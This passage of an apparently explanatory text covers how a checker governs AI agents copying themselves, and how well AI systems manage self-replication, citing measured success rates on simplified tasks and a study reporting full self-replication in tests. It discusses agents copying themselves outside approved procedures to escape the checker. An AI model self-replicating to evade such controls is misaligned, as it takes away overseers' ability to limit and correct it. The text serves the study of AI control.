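The checker must also be able to refuse a request without breaking a rule. Suppose another rule requires an agent to create a copy whenever the queue is full. If the queue is full and there is no room for another copy's duties, approving the request creates a conflict and refusing it breaks the rule. To avoid this, the checker would have to look further ahead and refuse a copy now if it could leave no room for one that the rules require later.

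### How far AI systems can copy themselves

Limits and checks work only to the extent that the designer controls copying, because an agent that can copy itself without using the approved procedure can also avoid the checker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates on 11 simplified tasks that involve skills needed for self-replication. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute cautions that models were still unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It had also seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. More recently, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that some stronger models can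 complete the whole process in simplified tests.
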